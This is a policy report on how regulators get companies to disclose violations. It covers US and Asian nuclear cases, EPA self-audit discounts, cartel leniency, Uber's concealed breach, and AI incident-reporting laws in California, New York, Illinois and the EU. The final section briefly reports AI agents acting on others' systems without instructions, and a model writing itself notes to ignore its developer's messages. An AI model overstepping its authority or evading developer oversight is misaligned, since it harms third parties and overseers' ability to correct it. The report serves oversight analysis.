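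The fines are small by the industry's standards. The maximum stays at $372,240 per violation per day in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in a little over nine hours. The NRC can fine a company for each day of a violation of at least Level III if the company knew about it and had a clear chance to fix it. The NRC can also keep a reactor shut, which costs the company far more.

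### The industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from a belief among nuclear executives that one more bad accident at any plant could close all of them. That belief gives executives a financial reason to care how their competitors run their reactors.

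About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other utilities spends around two weeks watching people work at a plant. The team reports privately to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums, which puts financial pressure on companies to do well. Chief executives also face pressure from their peers, because INPO's president goes over the results in front of all of them once a year.

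At Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, INPO's repeated private criticism failed for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote a scathing letter to the directors of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and its two top executives soon left. Supporters of peer review can argue that no NRC fine would have achieved this, though sceptics can reply that the company ignored INPO until the NRC closed the plant. Rees thinks that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power to intervene.

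INPO shares some of its reports with the NRC on condition that the agency keep them secret. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for access, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC. The judges held that the government could withhold information a company had provided voluntarily if the company would not normally make it public. They worried that companies would otherwise stop providing it. People who live near a plant therefore can't see the grade INPO gives it.

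Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply in the 1980s, and the industry credits INPO with much of the improvement. But the NRC was also imposing many new requirements in those years, after Three Mile Island. Rees, relying mostly on interviews and internal documents, explains convincingly why executives took INPO seriously, but this evidence can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

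### Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut. In 1993 the NRC fined the company $100,000 over the harassment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had raised doubts about safety instruments. The fine does not seem to have changed much. By then another engineer, George Galatis, was objecting that Millstone 1 moved all its fuel into the storage pool at each refuelling, although the plant's safety documents assumed that it would normally move only a third.

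Galatis formally petitioned the NRC about his complaint in 1995, and *Time* put the story on its cover in March 1996. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the practice for years without objecting, so having inspectors at the plant had not helped. By the end of March all three reactors were shut and could not restart without the NRC's approval.

In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for a safety-conscious work environment and to pay an independent firm to monitor it. Before restarting, the company had to show that:

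- workers were willing to raise concerns;
- managers resolved those concerns;
- a separate channel for concerns worked for people who did not trust their managers;
- managers could recognise retaliation and deal with it.

The monitors interviewed workers and reported at public meetings. In December 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, its largest until then, mostly for engineering failures and not fixing known problems. In 1999 the company's subsidiaries pleaded guilty to federal felonies, including false statements to the NRC about operators' training, and paid $10 million. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did.

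The $100,000 fine had little visible effect, while the threat of staying shut produced a detailed programme that outsiders could check. But the workers who told the monitors that they felt free to speak knew that their jobs depended on the restart, so their answers are weaker evidence than they would have been at a running plant.

### Davis-Besse

The cooling water in the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. In August 2001 the NRC asked plants about cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. It assured the NRC that earlier inspections of the lid had been adequate, although deposits of boric acid had kept inspectors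 from seeing all of it.

NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency accepted a compromise shutdown date of 16 February. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick had been holding in the cooling water, at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

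The warning signs were in the plant's own records. Rust had been clogging the filters on air monitors so fast that staff changed them every other day instead of the usual once a month. A photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Staff had reported several of these problems, but neither the plant nor the resident inspectors connected them. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC had missed the corrosion partly because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the reactor run into February partly to limit the company's costs. The FAA supervisor gave a similar reason for leaving Southwest's aircraft in the air.

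The penalties were mostly for what the company had told the NRC:

- In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and the company paid it.
- In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary signed a deferred prosecution agreement, admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and paid $28 million.
- Juries convicted two engineers, David Geisen in 2007 and Andrew Siemaszko in 2008, of misleading the NRC. Both received probation. Another jury verdict cleared a contractor, Rodney Cook.

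The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost about $600 million, and the two payments came to about 6 percent of that. Supporters of prosecution can say that, unlike in the Boeing case, individuals were held responsible for deceiving a regulator. But prosecutors convicted the people who had worked on the letters and never charged the executives who stood to gain from a later shutdown. Siemaszko's supporters said he had pressed for more time to clean the lid. An NRC licensing board later reviewed the agency's ban on Geisen and decided that the NRC had not proved he knew the statements were false, though his criminal conviction stood.

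Nobody measured whether these trials made other engineers less candid. The effect may have been smaller than at Schiphol, because the charges concerned false statements rather than an honest mistake that somebody had reported. Engineers who draft letters to the NRC might still worry about being prosecuted.

### Watts Bar

The NRC can also act before equipment fails and without first proving a violation. If complaints and interviews suggest that people at a plant are afraid to speak up, it can send the company a public letter describing a "chilled work environment" and asking what managers will do about it.

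In March 2016 the NRC sent such a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, about the control room operators at its Watts Bar plant. Operators had told the NRC that they did not feel free to raise concerns. The trouble came partly from a start-up in November 2015, when operators had doubts about controlling the water level in part of the cooling system but felt pressure from managers outside the control room to continue.

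After earlier retaliation cases, TVA had agreed under a 2009 order to review disciplinary decisions before carrying them out. In 2017 the NRC found that TVA had not fully complied, and issued another order. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of $903,471 over the 2015 start-up, partly because TVA had given it incomplete and inaccurate information.

The letter arrived about four months after the start-up, and the fine came five years after it. The letters' speed is a strong argument for them, because fear of speaking up does damage in the meantime. Their weakness is that the NRC learns about fear mainly from workers who are brave enough to complain, so a plant where workers are thoroughly intimidated may never get a letter.

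### Hidden cracks in Japan

Kei Sugaoka had inspected reactors at Fukushima for General Electric. In 2000 he told the Japanese government that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had hidden damage to its equipment. Officials passed his identity to TEPCO and spent two years on the case, relying heavily on TEPCO to investigate itself.

In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection and repair records at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), dating from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Several involved cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor's fuel. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned. By April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks, which left Tokyo at risk of power cuts that summer. In 2007 TEPCO admitted to further falsified records, some from the 1970s, that had not come out in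 the 2002 scandal.

Before 2003, Japan's rules gave nuclear engineers a reason to falsify inspection records. A part in service had to meet the same standard as a new one, and Japan had no accepted method for deciding whether a small crack was safe to leave. US plants could already keep running with a crack if their analysis showed that it was safe. A TEPCO engineer who reported a harmless crack could expect a long shutdown and an expensive repair, while one who left it out of the record faced little chance of discovery, because the company and its contractors did the inspecting. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, r (the sanction for reporting) was large and p (the probability of detection) was tiny. In 2003 Japan changed the law, adding a method for judging cracks and heavier penalties. The first change probably did more for honesty about small cracks, because it reduced what a plant stood to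 lose by reporting them.

### A hidden blackout in South Korea

On the evening of 9 February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor near Busan was shut down for refuelling when a mistake during a test cut its outside power supply. The emergency diesel generator failed to start, so the plant had no mains or generator power for 12 minutes, and the water cooling the fuel warmed by about 20 degrees Celsius. The managers on site decided not to tell the regulator or head office, and refuelling continued even though the plant could not rely on its emergency generator.

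The blackout became public about a month later, after a Busan city councillor heard talk of it and asked the plant. The regulator kept the reactor shut until the summer and referred managers to prosecutors.

The managers probably feared publicity more than any fine. The Fukushima disaster was less than a year old, and Kori 1, the country's oldest reactor, was running past its original design life against local opposition. The damage from publicity is the L in the earlier formula, the loss that a regulator can't waive. Dozens of people must have known about the blackout, yet it stayed hidden for weeks. Many witnesses therefore don't guarantee discovery if they all work for the plant or its contractors.

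The table compares what silence offered in each case and how the facts came out.

| Case | What silence or delay offered | How the facts came out | Main costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone | No challenge to faster refuelling | An engineer's petition | Over two years shut; $12.1 million in fines |
| Davis-Besse | A later shutdown | Workers repairing a nozzle | Two years shut; $33.45 million; two convictions |
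| Watts Bar | A start-up on schedule | Operators' complaints | A public letter, an order and a $903,471 fine |
| TEPCO | No long repairs for small cracks | A contractor's former inspector | Resignations; 17 reactors shut |
| Kori 1 | No bad publicity | A city councillor's question | Months shut; managers referred to prosecutors |

In four of the five cases, someone who was willing to talk exposed the problem, and no required report did so at the time in any of them. This supports protecting such people, and it suggests that the threat of heavy losses doesn't deter managers who don't expect to be caught. But all five cases became scandals. US plants file hundreds of event reports a year, and the ones that work don't become case histories. The cases therefore can't show how often plants conceal events, or whether American plants conceal fewer than Japanese or Korean ones.

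There are also too few plants to settle the matter with statistics. The United States has about 55 sites, and a concealment serious enough to become public might occur once in a decade. Every site has had resident inspectors, reporting duties, INPO reviews and the threat of fines at the same time, so there are no sites with only some of these for comparison.

### Fewer inspections and fewer reports

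The NRC is now changing several parts of the system together, under an executive order of May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. The biggest changes are to inspection. According to Morgan Lewis, the revisions approved in 2026 cut resources by about 38 percent for safety inspections and about 50 percent for security inspections. A team of two will now examine each plant's corrective action programme every three years, instead of a team of four every two years. The staff had noted that these inspections produced more findings than any other kind. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance.

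Another change gives plants more reason to look for their own problems. Until 2026, a plant that found a white problem itself could move up the NRC's scale of oversight and receive extra inspections. Such a finding still brings a follow-up inspection but no longer counts towards the plant's place on the scale. This addresses the problem in Scholz's model, where a company that cooperates draws closer scrutiny than one that evades.

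These two changes work against each other. A company discloses a problem if r, its cost of reporting, is less than pF, the chance of being caught times the cost of being caught. The NRC has lowered both r and p. Suppose inspectors used to have a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden problem that would then cost the plant $1 million. Disclosure was cheaper if it cost less than $200,000. If the chance falls in proportion to inspection resources, to 12.4 percent, that threshold falls to $124,000. The chance may fall by less, because the NRC kept its resident inspectors and dropped procedures that had found little. Whether plants will disclose more therefore depends on how much r and p have each fallen, which nobody has measured.

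Event reporting is changing too. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish all immediate notices of non-emergency events. The commissioners agreed in 2021 to consider changes, provided that resident inspectors did not have to take over gathering and passing on the information (Sieracki, in *50.72 Proposed Rule*). NRC (2022) recommended dropping six of the notices and keeping most of the others. In a later paper, NRC staff argued that some notices concerned matters that were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or could be followed in other ways.

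In early 2026 the NRC folded this work into a larger package (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026), which it proposed in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists changes that include new requirements for reporting non-emergency events and defects, and less routine reporting and record-keeping. The NRC expected to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). Dropping trivial notices may help by giving staff more time for serious ones. It will also lower the number of reports, even if plants are as candid as before.

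Enforcement has changed least. The policy revision that took effect in February 2026 consists mostly of clarifications and new examples, according to NRC (2026). In July the agency clarified when it would consider a fine for retaliation against workers (NRC, *Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026). Serious enforcement actions declined slightly in 2025, and companies handling nuclear materials, not reactor operators, received the most (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*, 2026).

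In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, counting 27 rulemakings under way and questioning whether the agency had adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety. The commissioners have asked for a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months. They have also let NRC staff make future changes to reactor oversight without a commission vote, and the NRC doesn't always publish the notes that announce such changes. By the 24-month review, plants will have fewer inspections, different reporting duties and a larger reward for finding their own problems, so if reported problems fall, the NRC will find it hard to tell why.

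## Do companies disclose violations without a threat?

Resident inspectors read the logs at US nuclear plants, so the plants' openness is weak evidence of what a company does when nobody is looking. The evidence from aviation is mostly about individual pilots and controllers, who often decide alone whether to report. A company has lawyers who can estimate the chance of discovery and the consequences of confessing. Environmental law, price-fixing and data breaches provide evidence of how companies respond to those risks.

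### A discount for companies that confess

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that find and report their own violations, under what it calls the Audit Policy. An EPA civil penalty usually has two parts. One depends on the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Under the revised policy, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company pays nothing for gravity if it meets nine conditions:

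1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for checking its own compliance.
2. No law or permit required the monitoring that revealed the violation.
3. It told the EPA within 21 days.
4. It came forward before the EPA or a plaintiff was likely to find the violation anyway.
5. It corrects the violation, normally within 60 days, and repairs any harm.
6. It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
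7. It has not had the same or a closely related violation at that site within three years, or a pattern of them across its sites within five.
8. The violation did not cause serious harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an order or settlement.
9. It cooperates with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first, perhaps because an employee noticed the problem by chance, gets a 75 percent cut in the gravity part of the penalty. The EPA also says it won't recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify and won't routinely ask for their audit reports.

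The EPA can still collect the economic benefit, so a company can't break a rule, confess and keep the savings, but this also makes the offer less attractive. Suppose a plant saved $30,000 by putting off a filter and would owe that plus a $100,000 gravity penalty if inspectors found out. Reporting costs it $30,000, or $55,000 with the smaller discount. By Kaplow and Shavell's condition, the plant gains by reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 23 percent, or 42 percent with the smaller discount. If the violation is a late form that saved the company almost nothing, reporting costs very little and is worthwhile even when discovery is unlikely.

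In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically less serious, and more of them concerned paperwork than emissions. Some were serious, however. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007), Toffel and Short count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, and the violations included illegal shipments of hazardous waste and missing pollution controls.

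Nearly 28,000 facilities had disclosed violations by 2020. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the EPA refused the discount because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. The EPA published this figure to reassure companies that it rarely uses the exclusion. The figure may also be low because companies seldom report serious events, for which the policy offers no discount.

### Who comes forward

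For *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short, a legal scholar, and Michael Toffel, of Harvard Business School, assembled a comprehensive data set on the Audit Policy. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled out their industry for attention.

The EPA targets specific industries through what it calls compliance incentive programs. It once wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to report violations before federal and state inspectors stepped up their visits. The mills learned at the same time that their violations were more likely to be discovered and that reporting them would bring a lower penalty.

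Short and Toffel also found more disclosure where companies had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* lists 20 states that passed their own audit laws from 1994 onwards, partly because industry found the EPA's offer too limited. State immunity doesn't bind federal prosecutors, so companies that had it still faced some threat. Short and Toffel's study therefore shows that immunity adds to disclosure where regulators also inspect and punish, but not what immunity would achieve alone.

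Regulators tend to inspect plants where they expect trouble, and those plants have more to disclose, which complicates the results on enforcement. An inspector may also point out a violation that managers hadn't recognised. Research by Stretesky and Gabriel partly avoids this problem because it covers only companies that violated the Clean Air Act. The companies that disclosed were more likely to be in heavily inspected industries and regions than those whose violations regulators had found. Sarah Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in?* finds that, among hazardous waste handlers, frequently inspected facilities also disclosed more often.

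One study of company accounts, however, suggests that formal sanctions can discourage disclosure. Pfarrer et al. followed more than 2,500 public firms over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected earnings they had misstated. Firms were more likely to do this under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal sanctions. Perhaps sanctions work differently when confessing brings no fixed reduction in the penalty. A company that corrects its accounts risks lawsuits and a fall in its share price, and nobody can exempt it from either. The study at least gives reason to doubt that harsher enforcement always produces more candour.

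Threats also cost money to maintain. Kaplow and Shavell expected self-reporting to save regulators money on inspections, but Short and Toffel found that regulators had to spend heavily on enforcement to get companies to report their own violations.

### Whether the disclosers improved

A company could report a few trivial violations to win the regulator's goodwill and then carry on as before. Toffel and Short tested whether this happens at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They describe disclosure as a signal, which in economics means an action that reveals what kind of company is taking it. A signal is reliable only if it is too expensive or risky for bad companies to fake. Adopting a code of conduct costs very little, whereas admitting a violation carries some risk, so it should reveal more about the company.

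The working paper version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. The evidence for both effects was strong only among facilities with clean records, and neither effect was significant among facilities with a history of violations. This suggests that regulators distinguished quite well between the facilities that would improve and those that would not.

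The journal version is more favourable. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that facilities that disclosed improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that the lighter enforcement they received was warranted. But because companies chose whether to disclose, the policy may deserve less credit for the improvement. A conscientious new manager, for example, might have both reported the old violations and fixed the plant.

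Stafford's results for hazardous waste are less reassuring about the sorting. Facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards, as in the other study, but the drop was larger for those with poor records than for those with good ones. Facilities with good records may have been inspected so rarely that there were fewer visits to cut. However, if facilities with poor records handled waste no better after disclosing, regulators were cutting inspections in the wrong places.

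Fewer inspections also lower the risk of being caught, and that risk led many of these companies to disclose. In *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short reports from later research that companies that had promised to police themselves complied better under certain conditions, and that monitoring them worked better than warning them. A regulator could therefore keep visiting a company that has disclosed violations but stop sending it threatening letters.

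### A reward for the first to confess

A cartel is a group of competitors who secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Members have strong reasons to keep quiet, and their customers often can't tell that a cartel exists. The US Justice Department has offered leniency to members that confess since 1978, but in the early years prosecutors decided case by case whether to grant it, and only about one company a year applied.

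The department rewrote the programme in August 1993. A company that confessed before an investigation began received immunity automatically if it met the conditions, and a company could still qualify after an investigation had started. Directors and employees also escaped prosecution if they admitted their part and cooperated, so executives could report a cartel without risking prison. Only one company per cartel could receive immunity. Applications rose to more than one a month.

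A company that confessed could avoid a very large fine. Rhône-Poulenc, a French company, confessed to its part in a worldwide vitamin cartel and paid no US criminal fine. In 1999 two other members, Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF, agreed to pay fines of $500 million and $225 million.

A rise in leniency applications could mean that prosecutors are catching more cartels or that there are more cartels to catch, so it does not prove that leniency reduces price-fixing. To separate the two explanations, Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model of how cartels form, collapse and are discovered, and tested its predictions on every indictment and "information" that the department filed over 20 years. An information is a criminal charge that prosecutors bring without a grand jury, usually with a guilty plea.

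An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose there are 200 cartels, and 20 new ones form each year. Prosecutors discover 10 percent of the total, or 20, each year, so the total stays at 200. Now suppose the reform raises the discovery rate to 16 percent, cuts the number of new cartels to 8 a year, or does both. The table gives the number of discoveries each year.

| Effect of the reform | Before | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Eventually |
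|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection only | 20 | 32 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Fewer new cartels only | 20 | 20 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| Both | 20 | 32 | 20 | 13 | 8 |

Better detection immediately increases discoveries, but the increase fades as prosecutors work through the existing cartels. Discoveries then return to the old level if new cartels keep forming at the same rate, and stay below it only if fewer form. Miller found the pattern in the last row, with discoveries jumping soon after the 1993 reform and then falling below their earlier level. He estimated that the detection rate rose by about 60 percent and the formation of new cartels fell by about 60 percent, the changes used in the example.

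This is some of the best evidence on disclosure in any field, because it doesn't require knowing how many cases went undiscovered, but it still depends on the model. In the 1990s prosecutors turned to large international cartels, which take longer to investigate, and that could also have reduced the count in later years. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, calls the empirical evidence on leniency scarce. Economists who studied the European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, found no evidence that it made collusion harder, although their data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision to the programme.

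Theorists also warn that generous leniency can help a cartel enforce its agreed price, because members can threaten to confess if one of them undercuts it. Restricting immunity to the first member to confess reduces this risk, because the cartel can't plan for everyone to be forgiven.

### Why one company has nobody to race

Each member of a cartel has to worry about the others as well as the prosecutors. As before, p is the chance that the authorities find out unaided, F is the fine and L is the cost that leniency doesn't remove, such as damages to customers. Let q be the chance that another member confesses first. A member that confesses now pays L. One that stays silent pays F + L if either the authorities or a rival exposes it, so confessing is cheaper when

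L < [p + (1 − p)q](F + L).

Suppose the fine is $100 million, damages are $20 million and the authorities have a 5 percent chance of finding the cartel. A member should confess if its total chance of exposure is above one in six. A 12.3 percent chance that another member confesses, combined with the authorities' 5 percent, is enough to reach that threshold. With four other members, each needs only about a 3 percent chance of confessing. Each member's fear also grows because it knows that the others are making the same calculation.

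When a single company has an accident or a near miss that only its own staff know about, q is zero. The company is back to the 5 percent, and even full immunity from the fine doesn't make it worth paying $20 million to come forward. Price-fixers also know what they agreed to do, while a hospital or an airline may not have noticed the event. Miller's results therefore strongly support immunity combined with a credible risk of exposure, but they don't show that a safety regulator could achieve the same by offering immunity alone.

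Two organisations that see the same event can end up in something like a race to report it. An airline and its maintenance contractor may both know about a faulty repair, and a regulator could favour whichever reports it first. Denmark's rule for air traffic controllers is similar in that a controller whose mistake a pilot has reported keeps protection only by reporting it too.

Spagnolo discusses proposals to go further and reward the first company or manager who brings hard information about an undetected cartel. Within one company, such a reward would set colleagues against each other. That may be acceptable for fraud, but crew members who each hope to be the first to blame the others are unlikely to explain a shared mistake well. Employees also depend on the same employer, as the staff at Kori did.

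### The conviction of Uber's security chief

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied its data. They had the personal details of 57 million customers and information on 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices companies' privacy promises, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, had testified under oath to the FTC about the company's security ten days before he learned of the new breach.

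Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber told neither the FTC nor the people affected. A year later, after a new chief executive had taken over and ordered an investigation, the breach became public and Uber dismissed Sullivan.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, the crime of knowing about a felony and actively concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting the concealment and cooperating. It had paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states. Nobody else at Uber faced charges over the concealment.

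Sullivan argued on appeal that the trial judge should have told the jury to look for a close link between the concealment and the FTC's investigation. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in March 2025 (*USA v. Sullivan*, 2025) and refused a rehearing in November. Sullivan then argued to the Supreme Court that other appeals courts did require such a link. The justices declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026), which leaves the conviction in place.

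Sullivan was punished almost entirely for concealment. Prosecutors did not charge him with letting the hackers in, and he would probably have kept his liberty and reputation if he had told the FTC. At Schiphol, by contrast, the controllers stood trial for the mistake itself. Security chiefs can avoid Sullivan's fate by making sure that somebody tells the regulator.

They can also take less honest options, such as leaving the decision to lawyers, avoiding putting doubts in writing, or classifying an intrusion as harmless research before anyone has checked. Supporters of Sullivan have argued that the line between a bug bounty payment and a cover-up is less clear than prosecutors made it seem, although few genuine bounties involve a false statement about stolen data.

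Nobody seems to have measured whether the conviction made companies more open. Counting breach notices would not settle it, because hackers' activity changes from year to year. The count would also be affected by a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that, from December 2023, just over a year after the verdict, required public companies to announce material cyberattacks within four business days. Ransomware gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so researchers could compare the share of those companies that disclosed their attacks before and after 2022. But gangs exaggerate, and their lists leave out the companies that paid, which probably have the most to hide.

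### Threat, immunity and outside evidence

The three fields differ in who besides the company could expose it.

| | Pollution | Cartels | Uber's breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could expose the company | Inspectors | Other members, customers, prosecutors | The hackers, its own staff |
| What confession offered | No gravity penalty | Full immunity for the first | No promised discount |
| Penalty for hiding | The full penalty | Fines and prison for those who confess too late | Prosecution of one executive |
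| Result | More disclosure after inspections, mostly of minor violations | A jump in discoveries, then a fall | Silence for a year |

Immunity led to more confessions in the first two fields, where companies could also expect to be investigated. Uber had neither reason to disclose its data breach. It had paid the hackers to keep quiet, and the law promised no lighter penalty for disclosure. Southwest's disclosure of its missed inspections is a partial exception, though a lenient FAA supervisor meant that disclosing them carried almost no penalty.

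This makes companies look different from the pilots who write to NASA, who give up almost nothing by filing. A company that discloses to the EPA has to pay for the repair, may have to hand back what it saved, and is reporting to the agency that could prosecute it. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is much higher. Discounts for companies appear to depend more heavily on inspection, but the evidence doesn't show that companies care less about safety than pilots do, since many of their disclosures may have been honest efforts to comply.

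An open investigation does not ensure that regulators find a violation. The FTC was examining Uber's security when the breach happened and had questioned the company's security chief under oath, yet it learned of the breach only when Uber announced it. Investigators who rely on a company's answers are unlikely to find what its executives choose to leave out. The FTC would have learned more from Uber's own records of payments and intrusions.

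## Incident reporting rules for AI developers

The Federal Trade Commission learned of Uber's data breach only when Uber announced it. Regulators of advanced AI similarly depend on developers for information, because most of the evidence about how a model behaves is on its developer's computers. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) repeatedly acted on other organisations' systems without instructions to do so. Laws in California and the European Union already required developers to report serious incidents, but it was unclear whether those laws covered these events.

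### What the laws count as an incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, developers must report any "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
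2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or property worth over $1 billion is lost, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured.
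4. The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

New York and Illinois have adopted the same list. Only the fourth kind of incident on it covers near misses, since the other three require actual harm. If a model carried out a cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer.

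Even for the fourth kind, the company first judges whether an incident qualifies. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an unreleased model had written instructions into its own working summaries, some of which told it to ignore the developer's messages. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company found 27 such summaries. This could count as deception that weakens the developer's control, but a company could also decide that it did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

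The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the Commission's non-binding guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches.

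### Deadlines, penalties and protections

The table compares the four laws. The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
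| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
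| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Employee protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the act | Yes, mainly for safety staff | EU whistleblower directive |

Under the state laws, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself. In the terms used earlier, F (the fine for the event) is zero and C (the concealment penalty) is up to $1 million. This is close to what advocates of cooperating first and punishing concealment recommend.

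Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for not following it. A candid report that a model got past its controls could be evidence that the developer didn't follow its framework, and none of the three laws stops the state from using the report that way. Lawyers would have to consider this when deciding how much to put in a report.

The state can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report too, but they face no penalty if they don't.

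New York and Illinois improved on California's deadline. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers an incident, so the company has some room to keep investigating before it decides that it has discovered one. In the other two states, the deadline runs from when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But Illinois also sends reports directly to its attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalty. Pilots distrusted a similar arrangement in 1975, when the FAA both received their reports and enforced the rules.

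*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require annual audits by an independent third party. The audits begin in 2028, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audits cover the developer's compliance with its safety framework, including its procedures for identifying incidents. Auditors don't have to check compliance with the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the act.

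The public will see only summaries. California must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

### Federal measures

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other laws apply only when an incident has particular consequences. Public companies must announce cyberattacks that are material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people about leaks of certain personal data. The FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is.

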